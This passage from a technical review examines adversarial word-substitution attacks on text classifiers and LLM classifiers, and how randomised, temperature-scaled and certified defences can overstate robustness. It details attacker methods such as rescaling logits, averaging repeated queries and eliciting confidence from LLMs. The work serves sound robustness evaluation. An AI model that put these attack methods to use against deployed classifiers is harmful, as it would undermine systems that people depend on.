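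The 2018 study that defeated the image defences listed signs that a defence hides useful information from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One sign is that attacks with less access to the model do better than attacks with more. An attacker with full access can always ignore the extra information, so if attacks with more access do worse, they are using that information badly.

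A defence called thermometer encoding showed this pattern. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 became 1111110000), so that gradients no longer existed. Its designers combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under direct attack, but adversarial examples made on a separate model lowered accuracy to 67%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treated that gap as evidence that the direct attack was failing, and a better direct attack then cut accuracy to 30%.

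The SST-2 results look similar, with 68.5% accuracy under live BertAttack and 35.2% on fixed examples. TextFooler and BertAttack don't use gradients, so the defence must be disturbing the scores they rely on. Carlini and colleagues warned of this in 2019, writing that randomised models were the most common kind on which existing gradient-free attacks failed. This suggests that a better live attack exists, but we don't know how far it would lower accuracy. Rewriting does correct the model's prediction on some fixed examples, so it gives at least some protection beyond confusing the search.

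The other warning signs are easy to translate to text:

- Random changes find errors that a directed search misses.
- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- Permitting larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Permitting unlimited changes still leaves some texts unbroken.

Wang and colleagues did not report any of these checks for the defended system. It would be simple to measure the effect of letting the attack change more words. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, Hou and colleagues found that TextFooler's success rate rose from 15% when it could change 5% of the words to 87% when it could change 30%. If the success rate against the defended system levelled off early, the cause would probably be a weakness in the attack, since an attacker who may change every word can turn praise into criticism.

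### Counting the best attack for each text

Reporting each attack separately can make a defence look stronger than it is, because different attacks may succeed on different texts. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 texts, leaving 60% accuracy. An attacker who can use both still leaves 60% if the attacks succeed on the same texts, but only 20% if they succeed on entirely different ones.

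*New CleverHans Feature* (2018) calls the remedy attack bundling. The experimenter runs every attack on every text and keeps the best adversarial example for each:

accuracy = average over texts of (1 if the classifier resists every attack, otherwise 0).

Accuracy against all the attacks together, counting an example as correct only if every attack fails on it, cannot be higher than accuracy under the strongest single attack and is often lower. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and Carlini and colleagues make the same recommendation.

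Published averages give only a range for accuracy under a combined attack. On MR, the full system kept 53.1% accuracy under averaging BertAttack, 60.1% under averaging TextFooler and 56.3% under ordinary DeepWordBug, so combining the three would leave at most 53.1%. If their successes were independent among the sentences that the system labels correctly, accuracy would fall to about 24%. They are probably not independent, since a sentence with a very clear sentiment should resist all three, so the true figure is likely to be between the two. Adding fixed examples and texts that avoid the detector could lower it further. In 2022, Hou and colleagues wrote that they had not explored such a combined attack for text, although a combination called AutoAttack had already succeeded on images.

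A combined figure is still an average, so a defender also needs to know which texts failed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. For a text classifier, those might be short reviews or MNLI hypotheses that depend on one word.

Bundling attacks requires an extra step when the classifier is random, because each added attack gives another chance for an example to succeed by luck. The experimenter should first choose the best example for each text, then submit it again on new random draws and count only those results.

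## Can misleading the attacker's search produce high scores by itself?

Misleading the search can produce high scores by itself. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) raised a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% by changing only the confidence scores that guide the search. The classifier still gave every text the same label, so any text that could fool the original version could also fool the new one.

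Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the MR sentences, with no randomness. They therefore show that misleading feedback alone can produce a gain as large as Wang and colleagues', but not how much of Wang and colleagues' gain came from it.

### Changing the scores but not the answers

A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each category and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the conversion:

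P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T),

where l_c is the logit for category c. At T = 1 the probabilities are the usual ones. A smaller T pushes them towards 0 and 1, and a larger T makes them more equal. The largest logit remains the largest in every case, so the predicted label stays the same. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives a recent example with a DeBERTa model that detects malicious instructions hidden in text. Rescaling with T ≈ 2 changed its confidence but left its false-alarm rate on difficult harmless texts at exactly 38.25%.

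With two labels, only the difference *d* between the logits matters, and the score for "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/T)). Here are some texts from the worked example in the first section, with scores rounded as 32-bit arithmetic would round them, then shortened for display:

| Text | *d* | T = 5 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charming and funny film | 3.18 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
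| Without "film" | 2.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Without "charming" | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Without "funny" | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| A quaint and comical film | −0.16 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.0003 |

At T = 0.02, deleting any single word appears to make no difference, so TextFooler has no basis for choosing which word to replace first. Yet "A quaint and comical film" still gets the wrong label in every column.

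Raina and colleagues attribute the effect to the narrow range of the scores, which gives the attacker a very noisy signal. They compared TextFooler's word rankings on the original and overconfident models and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

With two labels, the damage must come from rounding, not just from the narrow range of scores. The score always rises with *d*, whatever the temperature, so exact scores would put all the words and synonyms in the same order and TextFooler would take the same steps. In the 32-bit arithmetic these models usually use, the score rounds to exactly 1 once *d*/T exceeds about 17, and TextFooler cannot rank words whose scores tie. With more than two labels, temperature can also change the order itself. On AGNews, a collection of news articles in four categories, the same trick raised accuracy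 under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

Accuracy on MR also rose under other attacks, from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug. Under BAE, another word-swapping attack, it rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%. With BERT in place of DeBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.0% to 45.8%.

Making the model extremely underconfident had much less effect. Its average confidence fell to 50.00007%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 21.0%. About a dozen 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 50% and 50.00007%, and these were evidently enough to guide most searches.

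### How an attacker restores the signal

An attacker who can read the logits can divide them by another temperature, run the search on the rescaled scores and submit the finished texts to the original system. If the defender used T = 0.02, dividing the logits by 50 restores the usual scores. The attacker doesn't have to know the defender's temperature, because there are two ways to find a suitable one:

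1. Calibration chooses the temperature at which the scores best match the correct labels on a set of ordinary texts. It minimises the sum of −log P(correct label | x; T), which penalises confident mistakes heavily.
2. Direct optimisation attacks a validation set at several temperatures and keeps the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug for these trial attacks and a standard search method that narrows in on the minimum.

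These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

| Version of the model | No rescaling by the attacker | Calibration | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Underconfident | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.8% |

The original model also had 17.8%, so the attacker regained all the lost attack success. Calibration failed on the underconfident model, probably because the right temperature lay in a narrow range just above zero and the optimiser did not find it. Direct optimisation worked on that model, even though it tuned the temperature with a different attack.

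Calibration is more practical against an online service, because it needs only the outputs for ordinary texts, which look innocent. But both methods need the logits, or at least probabilities with enough digits to recover them. If a service returns 1.0000 for almost every text, rescaling can't recover the digits lost to rounding, and an outsider would need another approach. Researchers testing their own model have the logits, so they can always run this check.

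### Overconfidence as a side effect of training

A defender can produce the same effect by accident. In adversarial training, a model learns from altered inputs. Raina and colleagues tried a version from image research called DDi-AT, which seemed to make DeBERTa three times as robust. They traced the gain to gradient normalisation, which scales every training update to the same length and, as a side effect, makes the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer.

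They then added that step to ordinary training and to two other kinds of adversarial training, PGD and ASCC. PGD alters the lists of numbers that represent words, and ASCC restricts those alterations to blends of synonyms. The figures are again for accuracy on MR under TextFooler.

| Training method | Without normalisation | With normalisation | With normalisation, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
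| Ordinary | 17.8% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 54.3% | 15.1% |
| DDi-AT | not reported | 56.5% | 18.4% |

With ordinary training, which uses no adversarial examples, normalisation alone added 29 points, and calibration removed all but one of them. A researcher who compared DDi-AT only with ordinary training would have attributed the gain to the adversarial examples. Calibration also does not distort sound results. Without normalisation, it changed accuracy under TextFooler by less than a tenth of a point for every training method.

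The two ASCC figures of 15.1% may be unreliable. They match to the second decimal place, as do the figures for the other three attacks, which is unlikely for two separately trained models, so one set may have been copied from the other. The results for ordinary training and PGD do not have this problem and support the same conclusion.

Raina and colleagues also tested whether transferred examples would expose the problem without rescaling. They made examples on the ordinary model and submitted them to DDi-AT. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.5% to 52.5%, a drop of only 4 points, compared with 38 for calibration. DeepWordBug's examples transferred better, lowering accuracy from 66.7% to 48.5%, but calibration lowered it to 22.9%.

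The two models were trained differently, so an example that fools one may not fool the other. By contrast, examples that fooled the ordinary model would all have fooled a rescaled copy of it, because the two give identical labels. The large drop on fixed BertAttack examples in Wang and colleagues' transfer test is good evidence that the live search was failing, but a small drop would have been poor evidence that the defence was robust.

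### A defence with both real and apparent gains

Raina and colleagues also proposed a high training temperature as a defence. Dividing the logits by a large number during training forces the model to push them further apart, so an attacker may have to shift them more to change the prediction. DeBERTa trained at T = 200 kept 56.6% accuracy on MR under TextFooler, compared with 18.8% when trained at T = 1. Calibration reduced the 56.6% to 26.8%, cutting the gain from about 38 points to 8. The remaining gain is uncertain because the result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between training runs.

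Later work has not always repeated the check. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared defences on six datasets, including MR and SST-2. On both, high-temperature training and the paper's own variant, which adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty, outperformed the other defences. On MR with DeBERTa, training at T = 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, and the variant raised it to 49.4%.

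Wang and Lin cite the earlier paper's warning about an illusion of robustness, but they ran the attacks at default settings, with no rescaling by the attacker. Raina and colleagues, also using DeBERTa on MR at the same training temperature, measured 23.2% after calibration. The two experiments started from different undefended accuracies, so subtracting one figure from the other would be unfair. Still, the benchmark's top result may depend largely on scores that an attacker could correct.

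The same doubt applies to image classifiers. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks after training at high temperatures. Rescaling would be an obvious first test of that claim.

### Noise inside the classifier

AdvFooler adds noise to the hidden layers. It is closer to random rewriting because its scores vary from one query to the next. In the BERT version used for the main IMDB results, it adds noise only at the position BERT uses for classification. Hoang and colleagues set the noise level so that accuracy on the unattacked test set fell by at most one percentage point.

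Their theorem describes what this does to TextFooler's word ranking. Write h(x) for the values at one layer, g for the rest of the network, and v for the noise, whose components are independent with mean zero and variance ν. If the noise is small,

g(h(x) + v) ≈ g(h(x)) + ∇g(h(x)) · v.

The last term is a weighted sum of independent normal variables. It is therefore normal too, with mean zero and variance ν‖∇g(h(x))‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of the gradient. A word's importance *I* is the difference between the scores for the whole text x and for the text without that word, x̃. Each score gets its own noise, so the variances add up:

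noisy importance ~ N(*I*, ν(‖∇g(h(x))‖² + ‖∇g(h(x̃))‖²)).

The published formula leaves out the squares, evidently by mistake. If ν is 0.01 and the two gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the variance is 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Words whose true importance differs by much less than that will often swap places in the ranking.

Because the mean is still *I*, averaging should recover roughly the undefended scores. The theorem covers small noise at a single layer, so this is only an approximation when there is noise at many layers.

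AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB considerably, while original accuracy barely moved (92.1% to 91.9%):

| Attack | Accuracy, without → with AdvFooler | Average queries, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 11.9% → 49.1% | 439 → 2,759 |
| BertAttack | 8.9% → 40.7% | 367 → 2,645 |
| TextBugger | 9.2% → 42.4% | 500 → 3,261 |

Ranking the words takes the same number of queries with or without the defence. The attack uses all the extra queries under the defence to try synonyms, as one would expect if it keeps trying to replace words that matter little.

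Hoang and colleagues point out that a system that returned the same score for every text would defeat every score-based attack, so they also checked whether AdvFooler had made the model's scores useless. The average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy changed only from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB and from 3.9% to 2.3% on AGNews. Extreme overconfidence, which explained the results in Raina and colleagues' experiments, is therefore unlikely to explain AdvFooler's results.

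### What averaging did to AdvFooler

In their list of limitations, Hoang and colleagues leave attacks that average over repeated queries to future work, but they report a test of such attacks in an appendix. They adapted TextFooler and TextBugger to average in this way, first under the usual query limit and then under a limit ten times as high.

| Collection and attack | No defence | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | Averaging, usual limit | Averaging, ten times the limit |
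|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| AGNews, TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |

(For TextFooler on IMDB, the appendix gives a starting accuracy of 40.7% instead of 49.1%. That is BertAttack's figure in the main results, so it looks like a copying error.)

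Under the usual query limit, averaging made the attack less effective because it ran out of queries before trying enough changes. With ten times as many queries allowed, averaging removed about two-thirds of the protection on AGNews, which fits the theorem fairly well. On IMDB, it removed only 21% under TextFooler and 11% under TextBugger.

Averaging also weakened Wang and colleagues' defence least on IMDB. The reason could again be too few queries or copies for long reviews, and Hoang and colleagues do not give the number of copies. But part of AdvFooler's protection on IMDB could also be real.

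### When is the protection real?

If the noise is small enough, averaging a classifier over it gives almost the same classifier. The first correction to the average score is ν/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of g, where ν is the noise variance in each coordinate and g is the plain model's score. This correction goes to zero as ν does, so adversarial examples for the plain model should still work on average against the noisy one.

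Swapping words is a much bigger disturbance, and the average over many swaps can be a different classifier. Take "A quaint and comical film" again, with a score of 0.46 for "positive". Suppose the rewriter replaces "quaint" a quarter of the time, the score is then 0.70 on average, and its other swaps make no difference overall. The mean score is

0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.52,

so the averaged classifier gets the sentence right where the plain one gets it wrong. Some of the gain from random synonym substitution may therefore be real. Hoang and colleagues' measurements fit this picture, because the model's loss varied far more under random word changes than under AdvFooler's noise.

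HotFlip examples made on the noise-free model suggest that AdvFooler's noise is not always negligible. If the noise changed nothing on average, the noisy model's accuracy on these examples should have stayed near the undefended level. Accuracy was 48.3% with noise and 37.7% without it on AGNews, and 77.3% and 59.3% on IMDB. The noise corrected about half of HotFlip's successes on IMDB. Symmetric noise could do that only if nearly all of them lay right at the boundary between the labels, so the noise probably also shifted the average scores.

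More variation does not always help the defender, however. SAFER-style random synonym substitution, used without special training or voting, left IMDB accuracy at only 18.5% to 28.2% under the three attacks, well below the accuracy with AdvFooler. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of the method's outputs. A classifier that has not been trained on rewritten text makes more random errors, and a search that stops at the first wrong label can succeed because of one of them.

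### How to separate the two effects

An experimenter can separate misleading feedback from real protection by varying the scores used in the search independently of the classifier that judges the finished text:

| Scores used in the search | Finished text goes to the plain classifier | Finished text goes through random rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A: no defence | B: protection that survives good feedback |
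| Noisy | C: misleading feedback alone | D: the usual test of the defence |

"Accurate" means the plain classifier's own scores in A and a close estimate of the average score over rewritings in B. B − A is the real gain, and D − B is the part that comes from misleading the search. C − A is a second check, similar to Raina and colleagues' experiment, because the same classifier judges the finished text in both A and C.

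Wang and colleagues' SST-2 results nearly fill three of the four cells for plain BERT with synonym substitution on every input. A is 36.2% under TextFooler and 11.8% under BertAttack, and D is 74.5% and 68.5%. They did not measure B, but apart from sampling error it can't be higher than accuracy on their fixed examples (59.6% and 35.2%), because a well-informed attacker could always submit those.

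The real gain is therefore at most 23.4 points for either attack. The total gain was 38.3 points under TextFooler and 56.7 under BertAttack, so misleading feedback accounts for at least 39% of the gain under TextFooler and 59% under BertAttack. A better attack on the averaged classifier would raise both percentages.

Measuring B directly need not be as expensive as the earlier calculations suggest. An experimenter controls the random rewriter and can apply the same random choices to every candidate, so that two candidates differing in one word receive the same substitutions everywhere else. Much of the noise then cancels when their scores are compared. If each score has standard deviation σ and the two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

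2σ²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the variance is a tenth of what it would be with independent draws, so the experimenter needs a tenth as many copies. Separating two words whose importance differs by 0.02 would take about 14 instead of 136. The experimenter must then test the finished text on new random choices, in case the search has fitted it only to the old ones.

### Large language models as classifiers

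Neither finding appears to have been tested on a large language model used as a classifier. Raina and colleagues left such models out partly because smaller, specially trained ones did as well or better. On MR, DeBERTa had 89.0% accuracy, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had 86.5% without examples and 88.9% with five. Wang and Lin later repeated this reason, but it was already weak by then, since their own comparison lists ChatGPT-3.5 at up to 98% on SST-2, above DeBERTa's 95.2%.

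Many commercial language models return only text, so an attacker has no logits to rescale. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, computed scores from the model's text answers instead. For each SST-2 sentence, they prompted the model for 20 guesses, then for a confidence grade for each guess, from "Lowest" to "Highest". They converted the grades into points from 1 to 5, added up the points for each label along with some small constants, and used each label's share of the total as its score.

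The attack picks up to five words at random and keeps any synonym that lowers this score for the original label. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it succeeded more often than SSPAttack, the leading attack that sees only labels, and used fewer queries. Withholding the probabilities had hidden the signal attackers usually use, but the adversarial examples still existed, and the attacker could search for them using this score instead.

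The replacement signal can also mislead a search. With only five grades, many synonyms will probably tie, much as they do with rounded scores. Formento and colleagues also set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so their results do not show how well the attack would work on random outputs. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that successful attacks lowered stated confidence by 20% on average, and that attacks often changed between half and all of the answers.

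Small edits have less effect on some newer models. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic attacks, including synonym substitution, barely affect Jev, a model trained to make calibrated decisions. Jev's outputs vary between runs, so the benchmark compares each change with a noise floor, the variation expected without any attack. This comparison keeps random variation from counting as a successful attack, but it can't show whether that variation misled the attacker's search.

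## Do mathematical guarantees avoid the problem?

Mathematical guarantees avoid the problem of weak attacks, but only for the changes they cover. If experimenters can prove that no permitted change alters an answer, they don't have to search for one, so scores that would mislead an attack can't inflate the result. The proof holds even if attackers average repeated outputs, follow gradients or have a copy of the model.

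The proofs discussed here apply to a smoothed classifier, which labels many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof rules out every change in a stated set. If the classifier and the permitted changes are the same throughout, then

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy.

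A proof can fail for a text that is safe, and an attack can miss a change that would fool the classifier. The true share of safe texts is therefore somewhere between the share proved safe and the share on which the attack failed.

### How a vote can be proved stable

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) bases its guarantee on the overlap between random copies of the original text and random copies of the attacked text. Suppose a defence replaces "funny" with a random word from a list of 100, and "comical" with a random word from another list of 100. If the lists share 90 words, 90% of the copies made from "a funny film" could also have come from "a comical film". The classifier gives identical texts identical labels, so an attacker who swaps "funny" for "comical" can influence only the other 10% of the votes.

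SAFER turns this into a test in five steps:

1. List the synonyms an attacker may use for each word. Ye and colleagues include every word with a similarity of at least 0.8, measured on word vectors tuned to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart.
2. Group together all words that a chain of synonyms connects. Give each word a perturbation set, which contains the 100 closest words in its group, or the whole group if it is smaller.
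3. Make random copies of the text by replacing every word with a random member of its perturbation set. The set includes the word itself.
4. Classify the copies and count the votes for each label.
5. Calculate how far an attacker could shift the vote, and check that the winning label's lead is large enough to survive.

For the last step, write *o*ᵢ for the overlap at word *i*, using the permitted synonym that overlaps least. If the attacker may change R words, the largest possible shift in any label's share of the vote is

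q = 1 − *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*_R,

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. The attacker could take q from the correct label and add q to its closest rival, so the proof requires a lead of more than 2q.

In the earlier example, "A charming and funny film", if the overlap is 0.8 for "charming", 0.9 for "funny" and 1 for the other words, then q = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. With two labels, "positive" needs more than 78% of the vote for the proof to hold. If it has 92%, it keeps at least 64% under every permitted rewording. If it has 75%, the proof fails, although the sentence may still be safe.

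The bound covers the worst case, in which all the copies that don't overlap switch to the wrong label. Ye and colleagues proved that nobody can improve the bound using only the vote shares, so a stronger guarantee would need some knowledge of the model itself.

### How SAFER copes with long reviews

Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a review at once. A guarantee seems impossible at first, because the overlaps multiply. Twenty words with an overlap of 0.95 each give q = 0.64, and no lead can exceed 2 × 0.64 = 1.28.

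The grouping in step 2 avoids this problem. If a group has 100 words or fewer, every word in it has the same perturbation set, so the overlap is exactly 1. Swapping one member for another then does not change the random copies or the vote. The proof can therefore cover a 215-word review as long as nearly all of its words have few or no relatives.

Larger perturbation sets bring more words into this position, but the random copies also stray further from the original meaning. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues measured both effects:

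| Largest perturbation set | Original accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT and sets of up to 100 words, certified accuracy was 87.35%.

The true vote shares are averages over an astronomical number of copies, so Ye and colleagues estimated them from 5,000. To allow for bad luck in the draw, they required the measured lead to exceed

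2q + 2√((ln(1/δ) + ln L) / 2n),

where n is the number of copies, L the number of labels and δ the accepted risk of a false certificate. With n = 5,000, L = 2 and δ = 1%, the extra term is 0.046. In the example above, "positive" would need 80.3% of the sampled votes instead of 78%.

A 1% risk of falsely certifying each unsafe text hardly affects the 87.35% total. At most about 13% of the reviews can have been unsafe, so false certificates would add only about 0.13 points on average. The choice of test reviews matters more, since Ye and colleagues' sample of 1,250 gives a standard error of about 0.9 points.

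### What SAFER's guarantee covers

Ye and colleagues attacked undefended BERT with TextFooler, which lowered its accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. They did not attack SAFER, but argued that its accuracy under attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows only if the attacker stays within SAFER's synonym lists, and BertAttack's substitutes and DeepWordBug's misspellings can easily fall outside them.

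The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to any single copy. If an attack lowers the correct label's share to 64%, a vote over many copies still gets the right answer almost every time. A system that classifies one random rewriting, as Wang and colleagues' does, would be wrong 36% of the time, and the attacker could resubmit the text until the system misclassified it. Published after-attack scores for SAFER on IMDB vary widely, and some come from versions without the vote.

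A vote needs many copies when the correct label's lead is small. If that label's true share is 52%, a vote over 1,000 copies still picks the wrong label about 10% of the time. The proof covers the ideal vote, so a running system can do slightly worse when the vote is close.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. Their method, RanMASK, needs no synonym list. It makes many copies of a text, replaces randomly chosen words in each with a blank marker, classifies the copies and takes a vote. They train the classifier on similarly masked text, which suits BERT-like models because they first learned language by filling in blanks.

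If the blanks cover every word that the attacker changed, the masked copy is identical to one from the original text. It makes no difference whether the attacker used a synonym, a misspelling or an unrelated word. For a text of *h* words with *k* left visible, the chance that at least one of *d* changed words stays visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Write *p* for the correct label's share of the vote on the original text, and β for its share among the copies that show at least one of the positions to be changed. The guarantee holds if

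*p* − βΔ > 0.5.

The left side is the share of copies that get the correct label and hide every changed word. The attacker can't change those votes, so if they make up more than half of the total, the correct label wins.

#### A worked example

When 80% of the words in a 20-word sentence are hidden, four stay visible. If the attacker changes two words, the chance that both are hidden is 16/20 × 15/19 = 63.2%, so at least one stays visible in 36.8% of the copies.

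The size of the vote the proof requires depends on β. The safe choice is β = 1, which assumes the attacker can flip every copy containing a changed word. Zeng and colleagues instead set β equal to *p*, which makes the test easier to pass.

| Words changed | Chance that one stays visible | Vote needed with β = 1 | Vote needed with β = *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 86.8% | 79.2% |
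| 3 | 50.9% | impossible | impossible |

With three changed words, more than half of the copies contain at least one of them, so no vote is large enough for the proof to hold. TextFooler changed about three words in the average MR sentence, so at this masking rate the proof does not cover a typical attack on a sentence of this length.

Hiding more words would help in principle, but a sentiment classifier relies on the words that carry the sentiment. When Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words in SST-2, accuracy on unattacked text was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

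#### Two problems with the published certificates

Setting β = *p* weakens the guarantee. Zeng and colleagues justify it by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker will choose the words that matter most. Suppose the correct label has 85% of the vote in the two-word example. With β = *p*, the protected share is 0.85 × 0.632 = 53.7%, so the sentence is certified. But if the attacker picks two words that the classifier relies on, it might be right in 97% of the copies that show either word and only 78% of those that hide both. The overall vote is still 85%, but the protected share is 0.78 × 0.632 = 49.3%, and the guarantee fails. Using β = 1 would avoid this error but would certify fewer texts.

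The published certificates also appear to be one word too high. In the printed procedure, a counter starts at zero and goes up by one after each successful check. When a check fails, the procedure returns the counter, which is then one more than the last number of words that passed.

The SST-2 results have the same error. They list one changed word as certified when only 20% of the words are hidden, but a changed word then stays visible in about 80% of the copies, so the protected share can't reach half. The table subtracts one from each published figure. The median is the number of changed words that the method certifies for at least half of the sentences.

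| Share of words hidden | Original accuracy on SST-2 | Published median | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.4% | 1 word | 0 words |
| 50% | 89.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 84.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 1 |

The study's main claims of two words on SST-2 and five on the news collection AGNews should therefore probably be reduced to one and four. Even these lower figures depend on the lenient choice of β and on a 95% confidence level for each text, based on 5,000 copies.

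### Certified and after-attack accuracy side by side

Ye and colleagues report only the certificate for SAFER on IMDB, but Zeng and colleagues both certified and attacked some versions of RanMASK. On AGNews, with 90% of the words hidden, the published certificate covers five changed words (probably four, after the correction above) for at least half of the texts. With voting, the same version kept 55.1% accuracy under TextFooler and 41.1% under BertAttack. Accuracy under BertAttack was below half, presumably because the attack changed more words in some texts than the certificate covers.

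On SST-2 and IMDB, Zeng and colleagues attacked a version of their method that hides 30% of the words. They chose that rate on SST-2 because it kept accuracy on the original texts high, and on IMDB because it gave the largest median certificate on validation data. But by their formula, the method can't certify a prediction against even one changed word at that rate, because the word stays visible in about 70% of the copies.

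The attacks were very successful against this version. Under TextFooler, accuracy with voting was 12.9% on SST-2 and 18.0% on IMDB, compared with 5.4% and 0.5% for the undefended model, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT). The IMDB result can't be compared directly with SAFER's 87.35%. SAFER's certificate assumes the attacker can use only listed synonyms, while the attacks on RanMASK had larger lists and could change many words.

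A classifier can be certified against changes to one or two words and still fail almost completely under an attack that changes more. A classifier can also have high after-attack accuracy without a certificate, as RanMASK's results with different voting methods show.

#### Voting hides the signal from the attacker

Zeng and colleagues combined the copies either by counting each copy's label as a vote or by averaging the classifier's raw scores before choosing a label. These are the accuracies they reported under attack. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. The AGNews rows come from a separate set of tests, in which the undefended model was BERT instead of RoBERTa, so they differ a little from the figures above.

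| System | Collection | TextFooler, averaged scores → vote | BertAttack, averaged scores → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 30% hidden | SST-2 | 8.9% → 12.9% | 9.5% → 11.4% |
| RanMASK, 30% hidden | IMDB | 23.5% → 18.0% | 22.0% → 17.0% |
| RanMASK, 15% hidden | SNLI | 10.8% → 21.5% | 1.2% → 5.8% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | AGNews | 13.2% → 68.6% | 25.6% → 63.0% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | AGNews | 47.3% → 51.9% | 38.3% → 46.3% |
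| SAFER | AGNews | 26.1% → 78.6% | 29.0% → 63.4% |

On AGNews, hiding 5% of the words seems to protect better than hiding 90% when the system votes, but much worse when it averages scores. Only the 90% version has a useful certificate, because hiding 5% leaves a changed word visible in nearly every copy, and the proof then can't cover even one change.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's feedback. With little masking, the copies are nearly identical, and the classifier gives almost all of them the same label. The attack tests used 100 copies, so the vote share can change only in steps of one percentage point. If all 100 copies get the same label whichever word the attacker deletes, the attacker can't use the vote to rank the words, just as rounding hid the ranking for the overconfident models in the previous section.

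They support this explanation by measuring the entropy of the votes at the start of an attack. Entropy is zero when all the votes go to one label and higher when they are spread more evenly. The average was 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% of words hidden and 0.587 with 90% hidden. The systems with the most one-sided votes also gained the most from voting.

The result is reversed on IMDB for both word-swapping attacks, but the difference may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues say they used 1,000 texts per collection, yet all their IMDB accuracies end in .0 or .5, as they would with 200 reviews. With samples of that size, the 5.5-point gap under TextFooler would be about 1.4 standard errors.

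Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for research on robustness, and voting for deployed systems. Averaged scores give an attacker better feedback, but they change the classifier under test, and the published proof covers only the vote. A better test would let the search use averaged scores and then submit the finished text to the vote, so that the after-attack figure and the certificate apply to the same classifier.

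#### Adding parts that the proof does not cover

RanMASK's best results on SST-2 came from a variant that uses a language model to hide unlikely words more often. This variant raised accuracy with voting from 12.9% to 23.4% under TextFooler and from 11.4% to 22.8% under BertAttack. The proof does not apply to it, because the proof assumes that every set of words is equally likely to be hidden. An attacker's changes could affect which words the variant hides, which would break the match between copies of the original and altered texts.

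RSMI, described by Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, similarly combines two methods. It adds normally distributed noise inside the network and masks words that strongly influence the prediction, which it finds using gradients. Such noise can support a guarantee about small changes to the network's internal numbers, but that guarantee doesn't directly establish how many words an attacker can replace without changing the prediction. A proof for the noise alone also doesn't cover a masking rule that depends on the text. The evidence for the combined system therefore comes mainly from test attacks, and it raises the same questions about feedback and search as the evidence for any other empirical defence.

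### Insertions, deletions and reordering

An attacker can also add, remove or move words. SAFER covers none of these changes. RanMASK could cover insertions in theory, by adding a blank to the original for every word inserted, but Zeng and colleagues say it can't cover deletions, because the defender doesn't know which words are missing.

#### Text-CRS: a separate guarantee for each operation

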